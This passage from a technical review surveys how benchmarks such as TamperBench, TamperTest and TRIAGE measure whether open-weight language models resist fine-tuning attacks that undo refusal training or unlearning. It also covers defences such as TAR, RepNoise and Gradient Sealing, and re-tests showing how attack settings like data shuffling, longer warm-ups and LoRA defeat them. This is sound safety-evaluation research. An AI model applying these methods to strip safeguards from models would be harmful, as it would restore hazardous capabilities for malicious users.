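Here m_{a,c} is model m after attack a with settings c, s is the score the attacker wants to raise, and U is utility. The evaluator discards every attacked model that lost more than a fraction β of its utility, takes the highest remaining score for each attack, and combines these scores with a rule agg, such as the maximum or the average. A suite with one fixed setting per attack has a single entry in C_a, and a suite with no utility limit has β = 1.

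### One setting or a search

As Chen and colleagues' runs showed, one fixed setting can be close to the strongest attack on one model and far from it on another. Suppose that a share q of all possible settings would succeed against a particular model. An evaluator who tries n settings at random finds at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If 5% of attack settings work, 40 random tries have an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% work, the chance falls to about one in three.

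*TamperBench* should find better settings than random search would, because it uses Optuna, a program that chooses each new setting based on earlier results. The search varied the learning rate over a thousandfold range, the training length from 16 to 1,024 steps, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA attacks, the rank. It kept the optimiser (AdamW) and the number of training examples (1,350) fixed.

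The developers checked both fixed choices, the optimiser and the amount of data, with separate searches on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding two other optimisers, SGD and Adafactor, to the search did not produce a stronger attack. Chen and colleagues found large differences between optimisers at a single learning rate, so the choice of optimiser may matter less when an evaluator also searches over learning rates. The evidence for this is thin, because the search left out Adagrad, the strongest optimiser in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best harmfulness score from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Even a suite that searches over attack settings therefore finds the worst case only within the data and ranges that the evaluator chose.

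The embedding attack was run with only one setting, because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. It raised harmfulness only mildly on models with seven or eight billion weights. Since the fine-tuning attacks each had 40 tries, this could mean that the models resist embedding attacks or just that the embedding attack was poorly tuned.

Searching over many settings can also overestimate an attack's strength, because the highest score is partly due to luck. On a test with 1,273 questions, such as WMDP-Bio, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If 40 settings were equally effective and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about three points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this by using some of the questions to choose the setting and the rest to score it.

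### What the search found

*TamperBench* scores harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which a judge model rates each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A reply scores high if it complies and is specific and convincing. Utility is accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, and may fall by at most 10% in relative terms. The paper reports each model's worst result across all attacks and its average across the malicious attacks, which exclude fine-tuning on harmless text.

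All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90 in the worst case and 0.82 to 0.85 on average. Larger models were also vulnerable. In smaller searches of 30 trials, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86 under LoRA fine-tuning and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93.

The strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples written in the style of a jailbreak. Its mean score was 0.84, and the other harmful fine-tuning attacks all had means of at least 0.76. When attacks are this evenly matched, worst-case and average scores usually support similar conclusions, though the gaps between models can differ in size. Qwen3-4B beat its base version, which had no safety training, by 0.04 in the worst case (0.85 against 0.89) and by 0.08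 on average (0.76 against 0.84).

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but it had already cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18%. The developers also ran seven defences themselves on three base models, and none resisted the full suite while preserving utility.

A model can score low without being resistant to attack. After malicious attacks, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the eight-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84, but they refused about equally often, 12% and 10% of the time. The smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. Scores also depend on the judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.76 with a smaller model trained for the purpose. If models had to score below 0.80 to pass, Llama would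 pass only with the smaller judge.

### Why a suite needs a utility limit

Without a utility limit, a search for the most harmful model can pick one that is useless to an attacker. When the developers selected only for harmfulness, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The attacked model still scored high on StrongREJECT because it complied with specific, convincing answers, which a model that has lost most of its knowledge can write even when they are wrong.

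With the 10% limit, the search may use only attacked versions of Qwen3-8B that score at least 53%. A 20% limit would admit versions that score 47%, and in *TamperBench* this looser limit raised harmfulness scores, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. A suite should publish the limit next to the result, because changing the limit can change the verdict even if the attacks stay the same.

The limit on utility loss has two weaknesses. For a model that starts at 20%, a relative fall of 10% is two points, or about 11 of the 560 questions. The random error in such a score is about 1.7 points, so chance could decide whether an attack counts. The limit is also measured from the model's utility just before the attack, so it does not penalise a defence for damage already done. TAR's model began at 18%, so an attack had only to keep it above about 16%. Evaluators therefore need to report utility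 before the attack as well.

MMLU-Pro accuracy is a reasonable stand-in for a model's overall ability after tampering. In 28 cases, tampering lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least 10%, and scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of those cases. WMDP, a set of entry-level Python tasks and a biology research test were weak substitutes. Scores on the first two tended to fall along with MMLU-Pro scores but by less, and scores on the biology test did not correlate with MMLU-Pro scores.

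For unlearning, the limit on utility loss would probably do less to protect the score, because a badly damaged model scores close to chance on WMDP-Bio and a search for the highest accuracy would rarely choose one. The limit might even exclude attacks that matter, since someone who wants hazardous biology may not care if the model has become worse at history. The developers concede that a successful attack may not always need to preserve utility, but they defend the limit as a safeguard against overfitting to the harmfulness score. For unlearning, checking utility before the attack matters more than this limit.

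### A defence tuned against a weak attack

*TamperBench* also tests how much a good result depends on the strength of the attack. Some defences assume a weak attacker, such as a customer of a fine-tuning service who slips a few harmful examples into ordinary data. The developers therefore tuned two defences against a weakened LoRA attack with 2% harmful data and at most 64 steps. One was a version of TAR, and the other was Booster, which trains the model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning helps the attacker little.

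For each of three models, the procedure was:

1. Search 40 settings of the weak attack on the undefended model and keep the strongest.
2. Search the defence's own settings for the ones that best resist that attack.
3. Search again for the strongest weak attack and the strongest full attack on the defended model.

Tuning worked well against the weak attack in one case, lowering Booster's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Booster's score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model, and the score for the tested version of TAR fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the damage to utility in five of the six defence-model combinations.

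Under the full LoRA attack, every configuration still scored 0.82 or more. The tuned Booster model could therefore look almost perfectly safe or almost entirely unprotected, depending on the attack the evaluator chose. The developers had searched the weak attack's settings again against the finished defence, but this did not solve the problem because the limits of 64 steps and 2% harmful data excluded the stronger attacks. A result of 0.07 is still useful to a company that screens customers' training data and caps the number of steps, but it is irrelevant to published weights.

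These figures all concern refusal, so they are not direct evidence of whether unlearning removes knowledge. The developers studied only defences that make a model refuse, and left for later work what they call "ignorance-based" techniques, which aim to keep the knowledge out of the model. An unlearning suite can use the same search, utility limit and summary statistics, but it would need its own results.

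### Scoring the whole training run

*TamperBench* reports the best result of the search, whether it took 16 steps or 1,024. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) argue in *TamperTest* that a single score after the attack hides how long a model resisted it. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then fails is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end with the same score.

They fine-tune each model for 500 steps and test it at the start and after every 100 steps. Safety at step t is one minus accuracy on WMDP-Bio, so they measure knowledge, not refusal. Capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance score (TRS) multiplies the two, and the tamper resistance integral (TRI) adds it up over the T steps of the run:

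$$\text{TRS}(t) = \text{Safety}(t)\times\text{Capability}(t), \qquad \text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{TRS}(t)\,dt$$

The reported values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so they must be averages over the run, since otherwise they could be as large as 500. Multiplying at every step prevents a model from getting credit for being safe at one time and capable at another.

The table gives the scores of six of the eleven models, averaged over four kinds of training text.

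| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

The two best models have no special defence against tampering. Safety here is the error rate on biology questions, so a model scores as safer if it never learned the material. For example, a model that scored 40% on WMDP-Bio before and after attack and 65% on the general tests would have a TRI of 0.39, higher than any in the table. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored roughly 40% on WMDP-Bio before any attack. The TRI therefore doesn't distinguish lack of knowledge from resistance to tampering. To separate them, an evaluator would have to compare each unlearned model with its own original version and with a reference model.

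TAR's result shows why the capability term is needed. Its average safety was 0.917, which means that it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would guess right more often than that. It probably failed to answer in the form the scorer expected, since the *TamperBench* developers saw another TAR model omit the answer letter in 22% of its replies on MMLU-Pro. Capability averaged only 0.144, which put the model last. (Dahlgren and Muhamed's text gives its TRI as 0.161 instead of 0.145.)

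Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. Each test used only 100 questions, and changing the batch size from eight to four lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.314 to 0.292. Latent adversarial training leads the model with no added defence by only 0.005, and the two models come from different versions of Llama, so the claim that it outperforms that baseline has little support. Rankings were fairly stable across the four kinds of text, but all runs used the same learning rate, so the study did not test whether a stronger setting would change them.

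The integral also depends on T, the step at which the run stops. A model that resisted for 400 steps and then lost all resistance at once would get credit for four fifths of a 500-step run but only two fifths of a 1,000-step run. The choice of T therefore affects how much slow recovery counts in the score.

### Ranking methods with one small attack

A suite can also keep its attack small on purpose and use it only for comparison. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, published in September, take this approach. They are mainly interested in what unlearning changes inside a model. For a set of text C, they estimate how sensitive the loss L is to each weight θ_i by averaging its squared gradient, and then compare the original weights θ with the unlearned weights θ′:

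$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\Big(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\Big)^2, \qquad \text{shift}(C) = \frac{\|F(C;\theta) - F(C;\theta')\|}{\|F(C;\theta)\|}$$

They measure this shift on the forget set, on text about neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and on general text. A large shift on general text suggests that unlearning damaged the whole model.

Their relearning attack trains a LoRA adapter on 50 forget-set documents for five epochs (about 65 steps) at a learning rate of 0.00001, with the same settings for every model. They did not vary the attack's strength, and they acknowledge that a stronger attack would recover more. They claim only that an identical budget lets them rank the models, and make no claim about any model's absolute robustness.

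The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 69.8% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. General accuracy is the share of correct answers on MMLU subjects far from the forgotten topics, and the original model scored 65.7% on these. The recovered share is calculated from the other columns.

| Method | After unlearning | After attack | Rise in points | Recovered share | General accuracy before attack |
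|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 36.5 | 99% | 64.7% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 19.5 | 99% | 60.8% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 16.5 | 98% | 62.9% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 5.7 | 100% | 64.1% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 2.5 | 6% | 24.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 0.0 | 0% | 26.8% |

Ataee and Triantafillou compare methods by the rise in accuracy, which makes RMU look more than six times as vulnerable as DPO. The attack returned both to the original score, and DPO's rise was small only because DPO had lowered the score so little. Among the four methods that left the model usable, the ranking by rise reflects how much each one had lowered the score. The recovered shares are too close together to rank these methods, so even this small attack was too strong to tell them apart. Recording the score every few steps might have shown which model recovered first.

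The same problem could explain much of the rank correlation of 0.65 they found between the size of the internal shift on the forget set and the amount of recovery.

A small rise can have different causes. Gradient ascent and gradient difference left Llama-3.1-8B close to guessing on everything, so 65 steps did not restore it. On Zephyr-7B, however, the fine-tuning attack partly repaired the gradient ascent model, raising its general accuracy from 26% to 55% and its average score on the forgotten subjects by about 17 points. The rise can also be small because unlearning had no effect. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 81.5% on WMDP-Bio before RMU and 83.0% after, and the attack changed accuracy by about a tenth of a point. If a suite published only the rise, this model would rank among the most robust.

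### When scoring rules disagree

The scoring rule can change which model ranks first. The table shows invented WMDP-Bio scores for three unlearned models under three attacks, with lower scores being better. All three models keep a capability of 0.70 throughout. The TRI is averaged over the 500 steps of the forget-set run, and higher is better.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning on the forget set** | | | |
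| Before the attack | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 100 steps | 64% | 50% | 26% |
| 200 steps | 66% | 52% | 28% |
| 300 steps | 66% | 54% | 30% |
| 400 steps | 66% | 54% | 40% |
| 500 steps | 66% | 54% | 60% |
| **Other attacks, final score** | | | |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 30% | 52% | 48% |
| Pruning | 30% | 50% | 42% |
| **Verdicts** | | | |
| Worst result | 66% | **54%** | 60% |
| Average of the three attacks | **42%** | 52% | 50% |
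| TRI | 0.27 | 0.35 | **0.47** |

A different model ranks first under each rule. Model A has the best average because two of the attacks barely affect it, but the third recovers nearly everything within 100 steps. Model B has the best worst case, with every attack recovering a moderate amount. Model C resists the attacks longest and has the best TRI, though its score is still rising at the end of the run.

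For published weights, the worst result is the most relevant, because an attacker can try all three attacks and keep the one that works. The average would rank Model A first, even though 100 steps of forget-set training could undo its unlearning. The average is more informative about accidental recovery, where users fine-tune or prune a model for other reasons. *TamperBench* also uses the average as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker would need.

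The curve is useful when the attacker has a limited number of training steps, as on a fine-tuning service that caps them. It can also help show whether an attack is recovering knowledge or teaching it. Model A's jump in the first 100 steps looks like recovery. Model C's late rise could be new learning from the forget-set text, and an evaluator could check by running the same 500 steps on a reference model that never had the knowledge. If the reference model also reached 60%, Model C would have lost more knowledge than Models A and B, although the worst-case rule ranks it behind Model B.

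## Defences trained against the attacks in the suite

All of these scoring rules treat the model as fixed. But once evaluators publish a suite, developers can train their models against its attacks. This is a sensible way to build a stronger defence, and it works for some attacks. It also makes a low score on the suite weaker evidence about how the model would fare against other attacks.

### Simulating the attacker during training

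TAR (tampering attack resistance) trains directly against fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two stages. The first stage, Random Mapping, is a form of unlearning that assigns a random vector to each token and trains the model so that its activations on forget-set text point in the directions of those vectors.

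The second stage has two nested loops. The inner loop plays the attacker by copying the current weights and fine-tuning the copy for 64 steps. The outer loop measures how far the attack got, changes the original weights so that the same attack would get less far, and discards the copy. The developers repeated this 750 times, with the objective

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\big[\ell_{TR}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_r\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

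Here a is an attack drawn from a set A of training attacks, and a(θ) is the model's weights after the attack. The tamper-resistance term ℓ_TR is high when the attack succeeds, and ℓ_r preserves the model's other abilities.

An exact gradient of the first term would require differentiating through all 64 steps of the attack, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, which makes the gradient easy to compute:

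$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{TR}(a(\theta)) \approx \nabla_{\theta'}\,\ell_{TR}(\theta')\Big|_{\theta' = a(\theta)}$$

The developer works out how the attacked copy would have to change to lose the knowledge again, then makes that change to the original model. Scoring the copy at several points during the 64 steps lets one simulated attack represent attacks of different lengths.

The choice of ℓ_TR mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximize the attacker's prediction loss, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then quickly fell. Entropy, which BLADE also uses, worked better. The model learned to stay maximally uncertain about biology text throughout the simulated attack.

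For biology, the training set A contained six attacks, each pairing one of three kinds of text with one of two learning rates. All six ran for 64 steps with the AdamW optimiser and updated every weight. The developers then tested the model against 26 attacks of 500 steps each, varying the optimiser, learning rate, schedule, batch size and text. However, 20 of the 26 used the same biology collection as some of the training attacks, and only two used LoRA.

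The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. General accuracy is the share of correct answers on MMLU subjects unrelated to biosecurity, and the last column is the mean WMDP-Bio accuracy over the 26 attacks.

| Model | General accuracy | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Random Mapping alone | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
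| TAR, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| TAR, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR resisted these attacks far better than RMU did, and its resistance extended well beyond the 64 attack steps used in its training. It also lowered general accuracy by 12.6 points at the stronger setting. Developers can increase resistance by raising λ_TR, but this makes the model less capable.

One of the paper's smaller experiments is the most useful for judging attack suites. Early versions of TAR failed against an attack that combined fine-tuning on the retain set with fine-tuning on the forget set. The developers added a version of this attack to the attacks used in training, and accuracy under it fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The average over all 26 test attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Without the two test attacks of that type, the average fell from about 43.8% to 35.7%, a drop of about eight points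 compared with 29 for the added attack. This is a real gain, but the other 24 attacks are also fairly similar to the ones used in training.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Simulating attacks takes a lot of compute. If each of the 750 rounds simulates one attack, TAR runs 48,000 fine-tuning steps in addition to its own updates. Sharpness-aware unlearning, which Chongyu Fan, Jinghan Jia and others introduced in 2025, replaces the simulated attack with a small, worst-case change to the weights:

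$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\ \ell_f(\theta + \delta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The model has to stay unlearned not only at its own weights θ but at every point within a distance ρ of them. In practice, the method estimates the worst change with a single step in the direction that most increases the forget loss:

$$\delta \approx \rho\,\frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|}$$

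Each update then needs one extra gradient on the forget set, whereas TAR needs 64 training steps. The method is meant to leave the model in a flat region of the loss landscape, where small weight changes do not restore the knowledge. Its developers combined it with NPO so that models would resist relearning the WMDP biology knowledge they had unlearned.

The training objective also constrains the model only within radius ρ of its weights. If each step of a fine-tuning attack moves the weights by at most s, the attack is sure to stay inside this region only for the first ρ/s steps. Even within the region, the single gradient step used to find the worst point may miss it, as any search can.

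### Re-tests of TAR and RepNoise

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR and RepNoise using the models their developers had released. RepNoise, in its original form, makes a model refuse harmful requests. Its loss is

$$\ell = \ell(D_r) - \alpha\,\ell(D_f) + \beta\,\ell_{noise}$$

The first two terms keep the model good at harmless text and bad at predicting harmful answers, and the third pushes its activations on harmful text towards random noise. The defence's developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

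The original test of RepNoise always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues kept the developers' code and settings but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. The developers' published figures were within the range of the five runs, so they were not false, but they reflected only one outcome of an attack whose results vary widely.

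TAR showed the same pattern. Its developers had reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. With five shuffled runs per attack, the best run for every attack scored above 60%, close to the original model's score.

In TAR's case, the cause was a data-loading library. Tamirisa and colleagues found that it had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks used only data orders that TAR had already met in training. After correcting this, they ran a 1,000-step attack with five different orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps every time and then varied from run to run. They had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps in the first version of the paper, and they claim hundreds in the revised one. Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, so the runs that kept the developers' settings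 do not contradict the revised claim, though an attacker could easily run the extra steps.

Qi and colleagues also repeated both sets of attacks with different fine-tuning software, a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and tools. Attacks on TAR became more stable and generally more successful, and RepNoise ended up as vulnerable as the undefended model. The RepNoise result changed partly because the original code computed the attacker's loss on the prompts and on padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length, as well as on the answers, which wasted some of the attack's training. The original evaluation had a second flaw, which was that 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model.

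Small changes to an attack's settings greatly affected how well TAR resisted it. One of the developers' attacks raised the learning rate gradually over the first 30 steps and then held it constant, and its success varied widely. When Qi and colleagues lengthened this warm-up and gradually lowered the rate afterwards, the attack recovered most of the lost score every time. They had found from the attacker's training loss that TAR made the gradients enormous in the first few steps. They suspect that, without a longer warm-up, these early updates throw the weights off course and break the model, which then looks as if it had resisted the attack.

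This explanation fits TAR's training, in which all six attacks started at their full learning rate with no warm-up. A model that breaks down after large first steps would do well against all of them. Fine-tuning with LoRA also largely broke TAR, as its developers had reported. But only two of the 28 attacks in the first version of the paper used LoRA, so their success barely affected the average.

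Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned TAR on its own retain set, which should contain nothing about the forgotten topic, and recovered much of its WMDP-Bio score. Fine-tuning RepNoise on 100 harmless examples largely brought back the harmful answers. Neither method seems to have removed the information it targeted.

In a graduate thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Sarah Zhang (2025) attacked TAR with both full fine-tuning and methods that train few parameters. TAR resisted better than models without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded under some random initialisations and failed under others.

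Variation between runs helps an attacker more than a defender, because the attacker can keep the best run. Averaging hides that best run. If one run of an attack reaches 65% and two stay at 28%, the average is about 40%, which looks like a partly successful defence, though anyone who ran the attack a few times could get 65%. In their revised results, Tamirisa and colleagues average three runs of each attack and then average across the 26 attacks.

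### Training for longer

TAR simulated 64 steps of attack, and other defences simulate even fewer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and argue that each is built around a limited model of the attacker, such as a bounded change to the weights, a short simulated attack or a trained link between harmful and harmless behaviour. Nothing enforces the protection after the developer releases the weights, so an attacker who trains for long enough can go beyond what it covers.

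They tested the argument on six of the defences, each applied to four open models with seven or eight billion weights. All six were set up to protect refusal. The six include Booster and a version of sharpness-aware unlearning that Zloczower and colleagues adapted from biology knowledge to harmful answers, but not TAR or RepNoise. The attack was always LoRA fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (3,375 steps), run at three learning rates. All 72 runs on defended models ended with a higher StrongREJECT score than at release, with an average rise of 0.37 on the scale from 0 to 1.

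The count of 72 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model counts as more harmful if its score rises at all, and the rises ranged from 0.02 to 0.52. The 72 include a case of vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA), even though it kept Zephyr's harmfulness score below 0.07 at every learning rate. VAA trains refusals under small changes to the weights and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. However, the VAA-trained Zephyr scored only 0.43 on general ability before the attack, compared with 0.66 for the undefended model, and 0.38 after the attack at the highest learning rate. On Qwen3-8B with VAA at that rate, harmfulness rose to 0.36 before falling to 0.24, and general ability dropped from 0.46 to 0.26.

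On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528. In most runs, scores rose within the first epoch, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. Many of these defences therefore delayed the attack very little.

Each run used one random seed and one dataset, and the extra training repeated the same 9,000 examples. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether VAA would hold on Zephyr under a longer attack than they ran. The results concern refusal, so they are relevant to unlearning mainly because of the shared training technique.

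### The same attack on text the defence has not seen

More direct evidence on unlearning comes from a September 2026 paper on a new defence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, want to stop fine-tuning from teaching a model forbidden material, whether or not the model once knew it. Their method reduces the gradients that fine-tuning depends on. Inside a language model, many units pass their input u through a function φ that is almost flat when u is very negative. The gradient for the unit's incoming weights contains the slope of this function as a factor:

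$$\text{gradient} = c\,\varphi'(u)\,h$$

Here h is the input to the layer and c collects the other factors. If u is negative enough, φ′(u) is close to zero and fine-tuning hardly changes those weights. Gradient Sealing briefly fine-tunes a throwaway copy on the forget set to find the units whose inputs rise most as the model learns. It then returns to the original weights and trains them to keep those units' inputs below a negative threshold, using a loss that also includes the usual forget and retain terms.

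In the TOFU experiments, the models had never been trained on 20 of the fictitious authors, and the attacker fine-tuned them on one set of questions about those authors. The defender had trained on the same questions in one version and on different questions about the same authors in the other. The attack and its text were identical in both versions. The table gives extraction strength, as a percentage, after five epochs of the attack.

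| Model | No defence | Sharpness-aware, different questions | Sharpness-aware, same questions | Gradient Sealing, different questions | Gradient Sealing, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 13.7 | 8.2 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 21.4 | 8.6 | 19.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 21.3 | 7.3 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 22.8 | 8.1 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
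| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 93.0 | 48.1 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

Both defences cut the score by roughly half or more when the attacker's text matched the defender's. When it did not match, they helped much less, and in five of the twelve cases the model scored higher than one without a defence. An evaluator who published the attack text with the suite would have measured the matched case, because defenders could have trained on that text. These models were learning the facts for the first time, so the scores measure how well a defence slows learning, not how much old knowledge survived.

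The attack's learning rate was another choice that could favour a defence. On TOFU, the experimenters tuned the rate once per model on the version without any defence, then used it against every method. This treats the defences equally, but Chen and colleagues found that the strongest rate depends on the unlearning method. The fixed rate is likely to be too low for a defence that shrinks gradients, but an attacker who noticed slow progress could raise the rate or keep training. TAR seems to cause the opposite mismatch, with gradients too large for the rates in its own tests. In both cases, a fixed rate can make a defence look resistant when it only inconveniences the attacker.

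The sealing was also only partial. On one model, the average slope φ′ at the selected units fell by about 24% on forbidden text. With a gradient 24% smaller, plain gradient descent would need about 1.3 times as many steps to have the same effect, and AdamW's rescaling of the steps would cancel much of this increase.

On WMDP, the experimenters ran an uncalibrated attack on Zephyr-7B, with 150 updates at a very low learning rate. After 125 updates, Gradient Sealing scored 34.1% on the biology questions, compared with 34.8% for RMU, 36.4% for NPO and 38.5% for sharpness-aware NPO. The gap between Gradient Sealing and RMU is about nine questions out of 1,273. Łucki and colleagues had raised an RMU version of the same base model to 62.4% by fine-tuning on five examples. The WMDP attack was therefore much weaker than existing attacks, and these scores are a poor guide to how well any of the methods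 would resist a capable attacker. The paper's definition of success is stricter than its tests, because it requires every attack to fail in a class where the attacker may choose the objective, the optimiser and the schedule.

The amount of attack text matters as well as its content. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, found that some defences were highly sensitive to the number of attack samples, which made their protection inconsistent. The benchmark's two defences against the fine-tuning of language models are TAR and a 2025 method by Fan and others, which is most likely sharpness-aware unlearning. The summary of the findings does not identify which defences were sensitive, so the evidence that sharpness-aware unlearning weakens as attack samples increase is indirect.

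### Why the score can fall faster than the danger

Training against a suite directly optimises for lower results from the attacks in it, but lowers the results of other attacks only to the extent that they work in the same way. In TAR's experiment with the added attack, the difference was 29 points against eight. *TamperBench* found a larger difference when its developers tuned Booster against a weak attack, which then scored 0.07 while the full attack still scored at least 0.82.

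This matters for Che and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning recovered at least as much as prompting on 64 of 65 models. The finding depends on a gap between two numbers:

$$\text{gap} = \hat W_T(S) - \hat W_P$$

Ŵ_T(S) is the best result of the tampering attacks in the suite S, and Ŵ_P is the best result found with prompts. For the RMU model, these were 57% and 34%, a gap of 23 points. Suppose a developer trained this model against the fine-tuning attacks and results fell as much as in TAR's experiment, by 29 points for the attacks used in training and eight for other fine-tuning attacks. If the prompting result also fell by eight points, it would be 26%, only two points below the tampering result of 28%. A prompt that did more than two points better would then exceed the suite's "conservative" estimate. The prompting result might fall by less than eight points, because prompts are less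 similar to fine-tuning than fine-tuning attacks are to one another.

Even without training on the suite, trying many versions of a method and releasing the one with the lowest score on the suite favours models that resist those particular attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues describe a milder form of this. They added attacks to their test set when they found ones that broke earlier versions, then trained TAR to withstand at least one of them.

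Of the eight methods in Che and colleagues' study, TAR is the only one that trains against simulated fine-tuning. It also has the smallest gap between the scores after the best prompt (29%) and the best tampering attack (36%), at seven points. The argument predicts this, although TAR's model is also badly damaged and might score low under any attack. Damage alone does not explain the small gap, because the gradient difference model was about as badly damaged and had a gap of 40 points.

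Changing the prompt format recovered more knowledge from a TAR model than several fine-tuning attacks had in the developers' own evaluation. Qi and colleagues put the WMDP-Bio questions to the first released version in Llama 3's standard chat format and had people and GPT-4o read the answers from the model's free text. Accuracy was above 45%, compared with about 25% on the usual test. Part of the difference may come from the new way of reading answers. TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, traced the weakness to forget-set material that had slipped into their retain data, and the retrained model no longer had the weakness. Stronger fine-tuning would probably still have recovered more than the chat format did. But as an upper estimate of what users could extract, the results of the failed attacks would have been about 20 points too low.

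The same problem could affect Che and colleagues' other result, that pruning and benign fine-tuning help predict how vulnerable a model is to prompts. They fitted that relationship to models that mostly had no training against tampering. If developers start to train against pruning, a low score under pruning will partly reflect that training, and the fitted relationship will underestimate the risk from prompts.

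Nobody can yet estimate how often the pattern breaks for models trained against the suite, because the evidence comes from a single method, TAR. Even if fine-tuning had matched prompting on every TAR snapshot, the calculation used earlier for eight methods, applied to one, would give an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate.

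## Ways to keep a suite adequate as defences change

Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem years before anyone tested unlearning. They worked on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that their true label stays the same but a classifier mislabels them. By 2020 they had published many defences against such images, and stronger attacks had broken most of them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed poor testing and proposed a fixed suite called AutoAttack.

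### AutoAttack

The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, usually 8/255 of the full brightness range. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a step of size η in the direction that raises the classifier's loss L, then clips the image back into the allowed range (written P below):

$$x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_k))\big)$$

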